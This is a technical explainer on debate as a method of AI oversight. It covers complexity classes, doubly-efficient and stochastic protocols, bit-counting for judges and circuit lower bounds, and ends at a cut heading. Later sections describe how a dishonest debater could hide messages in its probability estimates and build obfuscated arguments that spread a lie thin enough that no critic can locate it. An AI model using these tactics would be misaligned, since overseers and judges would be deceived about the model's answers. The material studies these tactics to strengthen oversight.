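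Suppose Alice claims that a program stops, but only after a number of steps that has too many digits to write out. She commits to a table with a row for every step and a column for every memory cell. Bob gives the judge a pointer to a cell whose contents don't follow from the row above. The judge moves the pointer up a row and to either side, reads the few relevant cells, and checks one step of the program.

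Debates of this kind reach the class RE, which contains every problem where some program can confirm each "yes" by running until it stops, however long that takes. One example is whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in every case. The counterpart for interactive proofs is a 2020 theorem, MIP* = RE, in which the separated provers share an unlimited number of entangled quantum particles.

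*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) uses pointers to analyse two other training methods. In one, amplification, a person answers a question with help from a model trained to imitate the person's assisted answers. The person simulates a program one step at a time, and pointers link the program's memory cells into a chain. Each step changes only the links near the current cell, so the person never has to read the rest. Amplification can then solve every problem that some program is certain to solve, given enough time.

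Even the researchers who explain the pointer version of debate call it silly. It requires a table of unlimited size, which no real computer can store.

### What the NEXP protocol assumes

The copies must share no memory. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) suggest running several copies or removing earlier messages from the context before each question. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate begins. If Alice later suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, his partner answers the same question from the earlier notes. Alice's partner then sees both answers, and her team wins if the partner can tell which came from outside the room. A reader pointed out that a losing team could issue this challenge without good reason and have an even chance of guessing right.

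Honest copies also have to give the same answers, which is harder in ordinary language than in a formula. Another reader worried that a dishonest debater could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies would answer it differently.

Bob must also know what Alice's copies will say. In the two-variable formula, no single clause is false under every setting. If Bob always names (x or y), Alice can set both variables to true and win. He has to know her setting before he chooses a clause, and he can't ask about 10^30 variables one at a time unless he has unlimited time. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one model and that each knows everything the other knows. This is a stronger assumption than equal ability, which Chen and colleagues already doubted. One reader objected that a copy might spend all its effort on its own side of the argument. A reply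 suggested that the two debaters could share their internal activations as well as their weights.

This shared knowledge may make training unstable. Alice's copies have to agree with one another, yet a dishonest Alice wants to keep Bob from predicting them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can predict that and play paper. If each player chooses at random, teammates usually choose different moves and lose. Barnes and colleagues thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two teams used, at least one team would want to change. If so, a proof about optimal play gives little guidance about what training will produce.

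### What is left for ordinary models

The formula with 10^30 variables is far beyond any real debater. To report one value honestly, a copy of Alice may have to find a satisfying list for the whole formula. The difficulty of Bob's task depends on how Alice cheats. If her copies compute an arbitrary but fixed value from each variable's number, their answers will break about one clause in eight, and Bob will find a broken one after a few random tries. If their answers break only one clause in the formula, and Bob has no better method than checking a billion clauses a second, the search could take around 4 × 10^19 years.

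In the discussion of Hubinger's post, a reader argued that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally in games this hard, so arguments about optimal play don't establish that a real system is safe. Someone replied that this was true but not necessarily bad news for these methods, and that it meant researchers also had to find guarantees that hold when play is not optimal.

The commitment does not require exponential computation. An ordinary model can be held to one meaning of "between", or to one value for each entry in a table, if it can work out each entry when asked. Bob can still expose a contradiction by asking the same question twice, but he is no longer guaranteed to find the flaw in a consistent but false argument.

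Brown-Cohen and colleagues restricted their 2023 theorems for polynomial-time debaters to arguments that Alice can write out in full. They left open whether an honest debater could also have an efficient strategy when the argument is too long to write out.

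## Doubly-efficient debate: a written argument checked at one step

An honest debater that has to search 10^30 possibilities to find a winning reply will lose in practice, even though a theorem guarantees that the reply exists. Training on such a debate could reward lies that are easy to tell but take too much computation to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2023 protocols, which they presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, to avoid this problem.

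They therefore describe a protocol by three quantities: the time the honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge asks the oracle. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work, ideally asking a fixed number of questions however long the argument is. The honest debater must win in polynomial time even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation, which makes precise the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

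### The single-step check

Suppose a program M takes T steps, and at some of them it asks the oracle a yes-or-no question of up to l bits. Alice claims that M answers yes. The debate has three moves:

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript of M, including her prediction of the oracle's answer wherever M consults it.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
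3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step. If M consults the oracle there, the judge puts that one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Completeness is immediate. If M answers yes, Alice runs M and writes down each step. Every step is then correct, so she wins whichever one Bob names.

For soundness, suppose M answers no. Alice's transcript has to end in yes to support her claim, so it differs somewhere from the true one. Bob runs M himself and finds the first entry where the two differ. Everything before that entry is right, so the step that produced it had the right inputs and Alice wrote down the wrong result. The judge sees the error when checking that step, so Bob wins.

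Bob should name the first difference because later entries may follow correctly from an earlier mistake. If Alice is keeping a tally and writes 14 instead of 13, every later total is one too high, but a judge who checked one of those later additions would find nothing wrong.

An honest debater runs M once, which takes O(T log T) time. The notation O(T log T) means at most some fixed multiple of T log T, and the logarithm covers the cost of keeping track of a position in the transcript. The judge's time is O(l log T), because the judge reads up to l entries and each has an address of about log₂ T bits. If the transcript doubles in length, each address grows by one bit, and the judge still asks at most one question. (Later research counts the bits the judge reads more closely.)

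The snapshot game also limits honest debaters' work to O(T log T), but in the single-step check the judge's work doesn't grow with the program's memory. Bob can also compare Alice's transcript with his own in a single pass, so he doesn't need to search by repeated halving.

### Drafting laws

Contracts and laws show why the judge's time matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage of a long document therefore has to be right, but no expert can read whole contracts to score each training example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, unnoticed by the legislators who passed them. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent would search the draft and show the judge the phrase that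 mattered.

People answer the judge's questions only during training. When someone later uses the trained model, the debate still runs, but without human involvement. The user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects, and so relies on Bob having learned to object when he should.

### The caffeine review

In the researcher's review of whether caffeine helps students learn, the written plan is the program M. Alice carries it out and records everything relevant to each decision, such as the passage in a study that led her to include or exclude it. If the search finds 400 studies and each needs five judgements, a person checking them all would answer 2,000 questions. In a debate, Bob goes through Alice's 2,000 predictions and picks one, such as that a certain trial has a clear methodological flaw. The judge puts only that question to a person.

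So far the researcher has supplied the plan. The researcher could instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning and leave Alice to work out how to answer. Alice must then supply a witness, which here is a plan with a step-by-step justification. The program M now checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. Alice writes out the witness, then the transcript of M. If her plan counts only studies that a coffee company paid for, Bob can challenge the line where she justifies that choice, and a person decides whether the justification is clearly correct.

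The same proof works for this version. If the claim is true and Alice has a valid witness, every step of her transcript is correct. If the claim is false, no valid witness exists, so M rejects whatever she offers, and Bob can find an incorrect step in any transcript that ends in acceptance. The resource bounds are also the same. The published theorem states that the honest debaters run in O(T) time, but its proof reuses the O(T log T) bound from the simpler protocol.

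These amounts of computation don't include the work of finding the witness, which may be the hardest part. Alice loses if she can't find a good justification, even when the claim is true, so her loss shows only that this particular argument failed.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a flaw is clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by picking a random person to answer each question, so the oracle returns yes with a probability that depends on the question. M may also make random choices. It must now output yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when the right answer is no.

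A single written transcript no longer settles anything. If 30% of people would call a flaw clear, Alice can write "yes" at that step without recording anything impossible. By choosing the convenient answer each time, she could steer the review to almost any result. The protocol prevents this by making her state a probability and then leaving the outcome to a toss that neither debater controls. Each step goes as follows:

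1. Alice states p̂, her estimate of the probability that the next entry is 1 (a yes), given the entries it depends on.
2. A separate copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1, which an honest copy picks at random.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most p̂, the next entry is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob either accepts the step or challenges p̂.

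Say Alice states 0.75 and the copies name 0.83 and 0.41. The copies' numbers add up to 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24. That is below 0.75, so the entry is a yes. If one copy picks at random and the other can't see its number, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so one honest debater is enough to make the toss fair.

If Bob never challenges a step, the last entry decides the debate. If he does, the debate stops there and the judge checks that step. The judge runs it if it is an ordinary computer step, and asks a sample of people if it depends on human judgment. Suppose Alice has excluded a study and stated that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. She wins if the share of the sample who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The people who see no flaw don't count against her as long as there are about as many of them as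 she predicted.

### Programs that tolerate small errors

Nobody can estimate these probabilities perfectly, and over T steps, errors of around 1/T each can add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the program. M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input,

|P(M answers yes using O) − P(M answers yes using O′)| < K × D

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of saying yes to any one question. A small K means that small errors in the answers have little effect on the result.

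Suppose M asks many people the same question and reports the majority view, and each person says yes with probability 0.7. An error would have to lower that probability by about 0.2 before the majority would be likely to change, so K = 5 is enough however many people M asks. Now suppose M asks 1,000 questions whose answers are certain and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the report is wrong about 43% of the time, and K has to be about 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar example and argue that it is hardly meaningful to ask whether a count of uncertain answers is odd or even. Every program that takes T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, so the condition helps only when K is much smaller than that.

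### Why the random version works

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up. An honest Bob makes his own estimate at every step and challenges when his estimate differs from p̂ by at least 1/(2d). After a challenge, the judge draws 192 d² ln 100 samples and rules against Alice if the share of yeses differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more.

Suppose that every probability Alice states is within 1/d of the truth. The tosses then produce what M would have produced with a slightly different oracle that has Alice's stated probabilities. By the Lipschitz condition, this change of oracle shifts the chance of a final yes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. If Alice is honest and her claim is true, the chance of a final yes is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/150, and it is still more than 3/5 after allowing for bad luck in the sampling.

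If the claim is false, a dishonest Alice can bias every estimate slightly in her favour, but this adds at most 1/150 to the 1/3 chance she started with. If she biases any estimate by 3/(4d) or more, Bob will almost certainly notice, and the judge's sample will almost certainly support him. After allowing for sampling error, her chance of winning is at most 2/5. The gap between 3/5 and 2/5 is enough, because the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

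| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to the oracle | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot game, S bits of memory | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | At most 1 | Always |
| Single-step check | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | At most 1 | Always |
| Random judgement | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | With probability at least 3/5 |

The costs of the last two protocols stay the same when Alice first supplies a witness.

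The random version saves work whenever K grows more slowly than the square root of T. It is most useful when K is fixed, because the number of human answers then doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But even then, the published formula requires answers from about 20 million people to a single disputed question when K = 1, and from about 500 million when K = 5. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but the number would still tend to grow with K², because halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many samples.

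The debaters also have to predict people's answers very accurately. In the proof, with K = 1, an honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/1,200 by consulting the oracle many times. A real model would have to know from its training what share of people would say yes, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume models are more accurate than they are, and they leave open whether rougher predictions would be enough.

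### Messages hidden in the tolerance

The tolerance around each probability leaves Alice some freedom even when she is defending a true claim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied what she could do with it in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. She could, for example, tell the judge something unrelated to the question, such as whether some other hypothesis is true, by nudging her stated probabilities slightly up if that hypothesis is true and slightly down if it isn't. Small enough nudges don't affect who wins.

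Each nudge reveals very little, but Holland and colleagues show that the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that Bob also look for discrepancies that persist across a sliding window of recent rounds, which narrows the range of nudges Alice can make without being caught but adds to the judge's work. Their guarantee covers only this way of leaking information. The original theorem still holds, since it concerns only whether the verdict is right. It places no limit on what else a judge may come to believe from reading the debate.

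### A computer-checked proof

In November 2023, Irving announced a proof of the random-judgement theorem in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Irving called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step", and did the work mainly to learn Lean 4.

According to the guide to the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle questions each party asks. It measures time only by the number of these questions and leaves out memory. Its slightly different Lipschitz condition makes the theorem slightly stronger. The constants also differ from the published ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean versions if in doubt. The Lean protocol has no joint coin toss because it takes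 its random numbers from outside the debate.

### An earlier version in cloud computing

Researchers in outsourced computing had already settled disputes by checking one step. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client who hires several cloud servers to run a program and wants to get the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The method is usually known by the title of their 2013 journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*.

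*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how it works with two servers. Each runs the program and sends the client a hash of the computer's final state. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. If the two hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, the client repeatedly halves the run, as in the snapshot game, but chooses which half to search next by checking whether the servers' hashes match at the midpoint. It ends at a single step where the servers agree on the state before the step but not after it. One server then supplies the few pieces of memory that the step uses, with evidence that they match the agreed hash, and the client runs the step.

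The hashes commit the servers to memory contents they never send, so the client's work grows only with the logarithms of the running time and the memory. The method is secure only if nobody can find two different states with the same hash. A liar with unlimited computing power could find such a pair, so hashes alone would not give the guarantee Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted.

Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers. Several blockchain projects now settle disputes about computations in the same way. Nehab and Teixeira extended the method so that one honest party can defeat many dishonest ones, with effort that grows only with the logarithm of their number.

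*Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the idea to oracles that always give the same answer to the same question. Two provers, one of them honest, answer the judge's questions in place of the oracle. The first time they disagree, the judge asks the oracle that question and from then on trusts only the prover who was right.

### The cost of writing everything down

The single-step check and the random version require Alice to write out her argument in steps that a person could check, and T counts all of those steps. In the snapshot game she writes only one snapshot per round, but she still has to run the program for all T steps. Some people object that a powerful model's reasoning might not break down into steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held view that a standard computer can simulate any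 other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement is a computation too, so there should be a version that people can check and that is only polynomially longer than the model's own reasoning.

A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many to write out. If a model reasons in 10,000 steps and the version people can check takes the cube of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. Something like this could happen when a model has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. It might quickly recognise an unreliable caffeine study because the study resembles thousands of others, but a person might have to work through about as much material as the training data contains to check that impression. Alice could instead write out the model's short argument and expand only the step Bob disputes, provided Bob can tell which step is wrong.

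## Debate query complexity: how many bits the judge must read

The O(l log T) bound on the judge's time in the single-step check shows how the work grows, but not whether a particular judge reads 20 bits or 20,000. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) counts the bits the judge must read.

The debate is about a function f that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1, such as parity, which is 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones. Both debaters can see the whole input x. Alice argues that f(x) = 0, Bob argues that f(x) = 1, and they take turns writing single bits for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads some bits from the debate transcript or from x, and can choose each one based on those already read.

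The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which there is a debate where the judge reads at most ℓ bits and the debater on the correct side can always force the correct verdict. The judge is deterministic, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the debate can be any length.

### Walking down a circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. In this section, log means log₂.

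Suppose a circuit for f consists of AND and OR gates, and negates only input bits. The debaters start at the output gate, which Alice says is 0, and walk down towards the inputs:

- An AND gate outputs 0 if at least one of its inputs is 0. At an AND gate, Alice points to an input that she says is 0.
- An OR gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 0. At an OR gate, Bob points to an input that he says is 1.

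When the path reaches an input bit, the judge reads it, and Alice wins if it is 0. If the circuit outputs 0, Alice can keep the path on wires that carry a 0, because she can pick such a wire at each AND gate and Bob can only pick such a wire at each OR gate. Similarly, if the circuit outputs 1, Bob can keep the path on wires that carry a 1. The judge reads one bit for each gate on the path and one bit of the input, so DQC(f) is at most the circuit's depth plus 1.

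For example, the circuit (x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄) outputs 0 on the input 1, 0, 0, 0. Alice points to the second bracket. Bob must then choose between x₃ and x₄, which are both 0, so he loses after the judge has read three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this walk from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson used to study circuit depth. They state the bound for any kind of gate, but their proof does not cover exclusive-or (XOR) gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. An XOR gate's output always depends on both inputs, so neither debater can point to one input that determines it.

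### Checking one gate

A small circuit can still be very deep. If a circuit has 2^20 gates, about a million, and is 1,024 gates deep, the walk costs 1,025 bits. The single-step check costs only 23. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob names one gate, and the judge reads:

- 20 bits of Bob's message, which are enough to pick out one of 2^20 gates;
- 1 bit for the value Alice gave that gate;
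- 2 bits for the values on the gate's input wires, from Alice's list or from x.

The judge knows the circuit, so can tell what kind of gate this is and whether the three values fit it. Bob wins if they don't, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

The right side wins for the same reasons as in the original single-step check, so in general DQC(f) is at most log(size) + 3.

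The judge reads at most two fewer bits in the walk than in the single-step check. A circuit of depth d has fewer than 2^d gates that affect the output, so the judge reads at most d + 3 bits in the single-step check, compared with d + 1 in the walk.

### At least log n bits

A judge who reads at most ℓ bits always looks at the same place first. The second place can depend on the first bit, so there are two possibilities for the second place, four for the third, and so on. Altogether, the judge could look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 different places.

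If f depends on every input bit, those places must include all n of them. Otherwise, flipping a bit that the judge never reads could change the right answer without changing the verdict on any debate, and the same debater could still force a win. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, which means ℓ is greater than log n.

The parity of 2^20 bits shows how close the two bounds are. A judge who reads 20 bits has at most 2^20 − 1 possible places to look, one fewer than the number of input bits, so the judge must read at least 21. A circuit of 2^20 − 1 XOR gates computes the parity, so reading 23 bits is enough.

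| How the judge finds the parity of 2^20 bits | Bits the debaters write | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Without a debate | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| Repeated halving, as in the ledger game | 40 | At most 41 |
| Single-step check | 1,048,595 | 23 |

With halving, the judge reads two bits per round, because Alice's parity for one half also determines her claim about the other. With the single-step check, the judge reads 18 fewer bits in total than with halving, but Alice has to write about a million more bits.

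### Debating the judge's own computation

In the debate about a quantified formula, the judge reads every move and then evaluates the formula, which could mean reading thousands of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a lemma that reduces how much the judge must read by having the debaters do the judge's work and argue about whether they did it correctly.

Suppose a circuit of m gates can compute the judge's verdict in some debate from the transcript and x. The debaters hold the debate as usual, but the judge doesn't read it yet. Alice then writes the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one gate. The judge checks that gate, which requires reading log m + 3 bits. If the original judge would have ruled for Bob, Alice must either write an output value that rules for Bob or write a wrong value somewhere that Bob can find. If the circuit has a billion gates, the judge needs to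 read only 33 bits.

Applying the lemma a second time doesn't help. The new judge might have to look at any of Alice's m values, and a circuit that depends on m bits needs at least m − 1 gates.

### What PSPACE/poly means

The lemma leads to the paper's main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

The suffix "/poly" means that the program receives advice along with the question. The advice is a string of polynomial length that is guaranteed to be correct. It is the same for all questions of length n, so it is too short to contain the answer to each one.

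The theorem needs advice because DQC allows a different debate for each input length n, and no single program has to produce them all. Suppose the right answer depends only on n, and is yes if the nth computer program eventually stops. No algorithm can work this out for every n. But for each n, there is a judge that has the right verdict built in and reads nothing. A program can also answer correctly if it is given that verdict as one bit of advice.

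To prove that every function in PSPACE/poly has a debate in which the judge reads few bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from Irving and colleagues' theorem that DEBATE = PSPACE. A polynomial-size circuit with the advice built in can replace the polynomial-time judge. If the circuit has n³ gates, the lemma reduces the number of bits the judge must read to 3 log n + 3.

For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a × log n bits, for some fixed number a. The judge then has fewer than n^a places to look, so the advice can be a table of polynomial length that lists, for each possible sequence of bits read so far, where the judge looks next or what verdict it reaches.

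The debate might still be extremely long, but the debaters can skip any round in which the judge never reads either bit. Later moves may depend on what happened in a skipped round, so the honest debater imagines that the opponent wrote a 0 there. This works because a winning strategy wins against every possible reply. The shortened debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, so a program can work out who wins using polynomial memory.

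The theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper allows the number of queries for an n-bit input to be any fixed multiple of log n, and the multiple depends on the problem. For a million-bit input and a judge's circuit of n³ gates, the guaranteed bound is 63 queries. For functions outside PSPACE/poly, no fixed multiple is enough. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that verifying a million-bit input takes only around 20 queries however complex the problem is.

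### A judge who tosses coins

Randomness reduces the number of bits the judge must read only slightly, though it often makes checking easier in other settings. If f depends on all n bits of its input, a judge that can toss coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits in the worst case.

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose, for each position i, two inputs that differ only at i and have different right answers. Alice plays as she honestly would on the input whose answer is 0, and Bob plays as he honestly would on the other. The transcript is the same for both inputs, so the judge must read bit i to tell who is right. For any fixed series of coin tosses, if the judge reads fewer than log n − 3 bits, there are fewer than n/8 positions it could read. It therefore can't tell the two inputs apart in at least seven eighths of the pairs, and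 it gets one input in each of those pairs wrong. The error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than a third.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to remove the coin tosses. If a randomised judge reads q bits of a debate with k rounds, some judge without coins can decide the same question by reading fewer than q + log(2k + n) + 10 bits. A majority vote over 12(2k + n) well-chosen series of coin tosses always gives the right verdict, and the debaters can check that vote using the lemma. For debates of polynomial length, the number of extra bits is again at most a constant multiple of log n.

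These results cover judges who use coin tosses to approximate a fixed rule for deciding the debate, but not protocols like Shamir's, where the prover has to respond to the judge's random numbers. The judge in the PCP theorem reads only three bits of the proof but also reads the whole question, and DQC would count the bits of the question too.

### The link to circuit size

The bound from the single-step check also means that a lower bound on the bits a judge must read gives a lower bound on circuit size. If someone proved that a function needs a judge who reads at least log n + 6 bits, then log(size) + 3 would be at least log n + 6 for every circuit that computes the function, so each circuit's size would be at least 8n.

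Results of this kind have been very hard to obtain. Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, but he did so by counting, without identifying any such function (recounted in Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026, *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*). A similar count shows that for most functions of 1,000 bits, the judge has to read about 990, because there are too few possible judges who read less to cover that many functions. For specific functions, decades of work had proved lower bounds of only small multiples of n gates.

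Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare 8n with the record of about 5n that Iwama and Morizumi set in 2002 for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. If gates may compute any function of two bits, including XOR, the record as of February 2026 was 3.1n, which Li and Yang proved in 2022. The choice of gates matters. For example, parity takes n − 1 XOR gates, but Schnorr proved that it takes 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates, even if NOT gates are free.

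The single-step check works for any two-input gate, because the judge only compares three bits with a short table. The circuit lower bound to improve on was therefore 3.1n, the best known for circuits that can use any such gate. A proof that the judge must read log n + 5 bits for some function in NP would have improved on it, because that function would then need circuits of size 4n.

Both records were broken in November 2026. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) cites a bound of about 4n by Mishra and Santhanam, for a function in P and circuits with any two-input gates. On 24 November, OpenAI published a paper on matrix multiplication, written by one of its models, that contained a much stronger bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. This bound grows as n times a power of log n, so it eventually exceeds 8n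 and every other fixed multiple of n. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed the result's importance until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

OpenAI proved the bound for tensor networks, a related model of computation. The website Go Check Yourself, which audits mathematical proofs, proved in Lean that the bound carries over to circuits with any two-input gates (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

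A proof that some function needs log n + 6 bits would therefore no longer break the circuit record. For any fixed c, a lower bound of log n + c bits implies only that circuits need at least 2^(c−3) × n gates, so a new record would now require the excess over log n to grow with n. The new circuit bound also doesn't show that the judge must read many bits in debates about lists, because another protocol might need fewer than the single-step check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether every efficiently computable function has a very low DQC.

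### What the count leaves out

In the example, 20 of the 23 bits give the address of the disputed gate. The other three might show that Alice wrote 0 for an AND gate whose inputs are both 1. That is enough to decide the debate, but the judge learns nothing about why her answer was wrong. The judge must also look up the gate in a wiring diagram with a million entries and trust that the diagram is correct. The bit count does not include the diagram or any advice the judge relies on.

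The debate can be far longer than what the judge reads. Even after the debaters skip the rounds that don't matter, a judge who reads 23 bits could need a debate of more than eight million rounds.

The count also excludes the debaters' work. This may not matter much if everyone has the circuit, because each debater only has to evaluate it once, and the 23 bits are enough for ordinary models. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the honest debater may need exponential time however little the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when debaters have limited computation, and whether debates between real language models would need so few queries.

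Counting bits works poorly for human judgement. The lemma requires a circuit for the judge's reasoning, and nobody has one for a person. One could add a special gate that stands for a question to a person, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. But if the question takes 4,000 bits to write and Bob disputes that gate, the judge has to read all 4,000, and the logarithmic limit on bits no longer holds. Li and colleagues instead count questions to the human-judgement oracle, so a 4,000-bit question counts the same as a much shorter one.

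## Obfuscated arguments: a flaw neither debater can find

If a model's argument has 10,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes 10,000 smaller steps, the single-step check makes Alice write out 100 million smaller steps. Recursive debate is meant to avoid most of that work by expanding only the step Bob disputes.

### Expanding only the disputed step

Brown-Cohen and Irving studied this idea in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* by adding a second oracle. The human oracle still stands for people's judgement, and the new model oracle stands for what a trained model can work out quickly. Either can now reply "don't know" as well as yes or no. The model oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and usually more. A known program can also break any question for the model oracle into steps that people can judge. With the numbers above, the debate goes as follows:

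1. Alice writes out her 10,000 steps, including the model oracle's answers.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 10,000 steps that a person could judge.
4. Bob names one of those.
5. The judge checks it, with at most one question to a person.

Alice writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. In general, if each of T steps expands into T more, the number of steps she writes falls from T² to 2T. The reduction is larger with more levels. With four levels of 10,000 steps each, Alice would write 40,000 steps instead of 10^16.

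But Bob has to know which step to name. He can only compare Alice's answers with the model oracle's, and the oracle may return "don't know" for every question in her argument, even though Alice can still answer each one yes or no. If one of her 10,000 answers is wrong, Bob may have to expand them all to find it, which the protocol was meant to avoid.

### A number with hidden factors

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) illustrates the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes from a set of public factoring challenges. Nobody has published its factors.

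A computer can quickly show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. For RSA-2048, a similar test takes only a few thousand multiplications.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into 100 intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of her 100 claims is false. He would have to factor the number to know which one. Alice can't factor it either, but she only has to place the boundaries so that every interval seems equally likely to contain a factor.

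Bob picks an interval at random, and Alice divides it into 100 smaller ones. After five rounds he has reached one of 100^5, or 10^10, possible intervals, and at most two of those contain a factor. His chance of having found a false claim is therefore at most 2 in 10^10. The debate would also need well over a hundred more rounds to reach a single number the judge could test.

### What the judge sees

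Bob can prove that his test is reliable, but Alice can copy his complaint by saying that his proof contains a mistake she can't find. The judge now has two long arguments, each with a critic who insists it is flawed but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and so will nearly every step in Alice's. If her argument has two false steps among 10^10, the judge would have to check about three billion to have an even chance of finding one.

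Barnes and Christiano didn't think this lie would succeed. A proof that the test works is fairly short, so Bob could persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be easy to find, whereas factoring is known to be hard. They worried about obfuscated arguments that look no different from honest ones, since an honest argument can also be long, depend on every step, and be impractical to search for errors. Obfuscated lies will win if the judge trusts any argument in which the critic can't locate a flaw, but honest arguments of this kind will lose if the judge sides with the critic.

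One reader suggested that Bob should start a new debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but Bob's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach will get messy but have no argument that would convince anyone else.

### Spreading the error thin

Alice can build such an argument without a famous hard problem, using a recipe in formal logic from Barnes and Christiano. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

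She defends each of them the same way, with two more uncertain statements, B and C. The arrow below means "implies", so a claim with an arrow is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B → A | A is false and B is true |
| (B → A) → A | A and B are both false |
| C → (A → F) | A and C are both true |
| (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) | A is true and C is false |

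Exactly one of the four claims is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. To either debater, each claim looks about 99.9% likely to be true.

In ordinary language, Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. After doing this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to make her answer easy to defend.

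Barnes and colleagues had described a similar trick with counting. Suppose both debaters know the exact total for a large range and can count very small parts of it exactly, but can only estimate the totals for parts in between. Alice overstates the total by 8 and divides the excess evenly whenever she splits the range. Her count for each half is then only 4 too high, which is well within the error of Bob's estimate, so he has to guess which half to attack. After 20 halvings there are about a million small parts, and at most eight need to have a wrong count. Bob's chance of reaching one of them is less than 1 in 100,000.

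### Debates about physics

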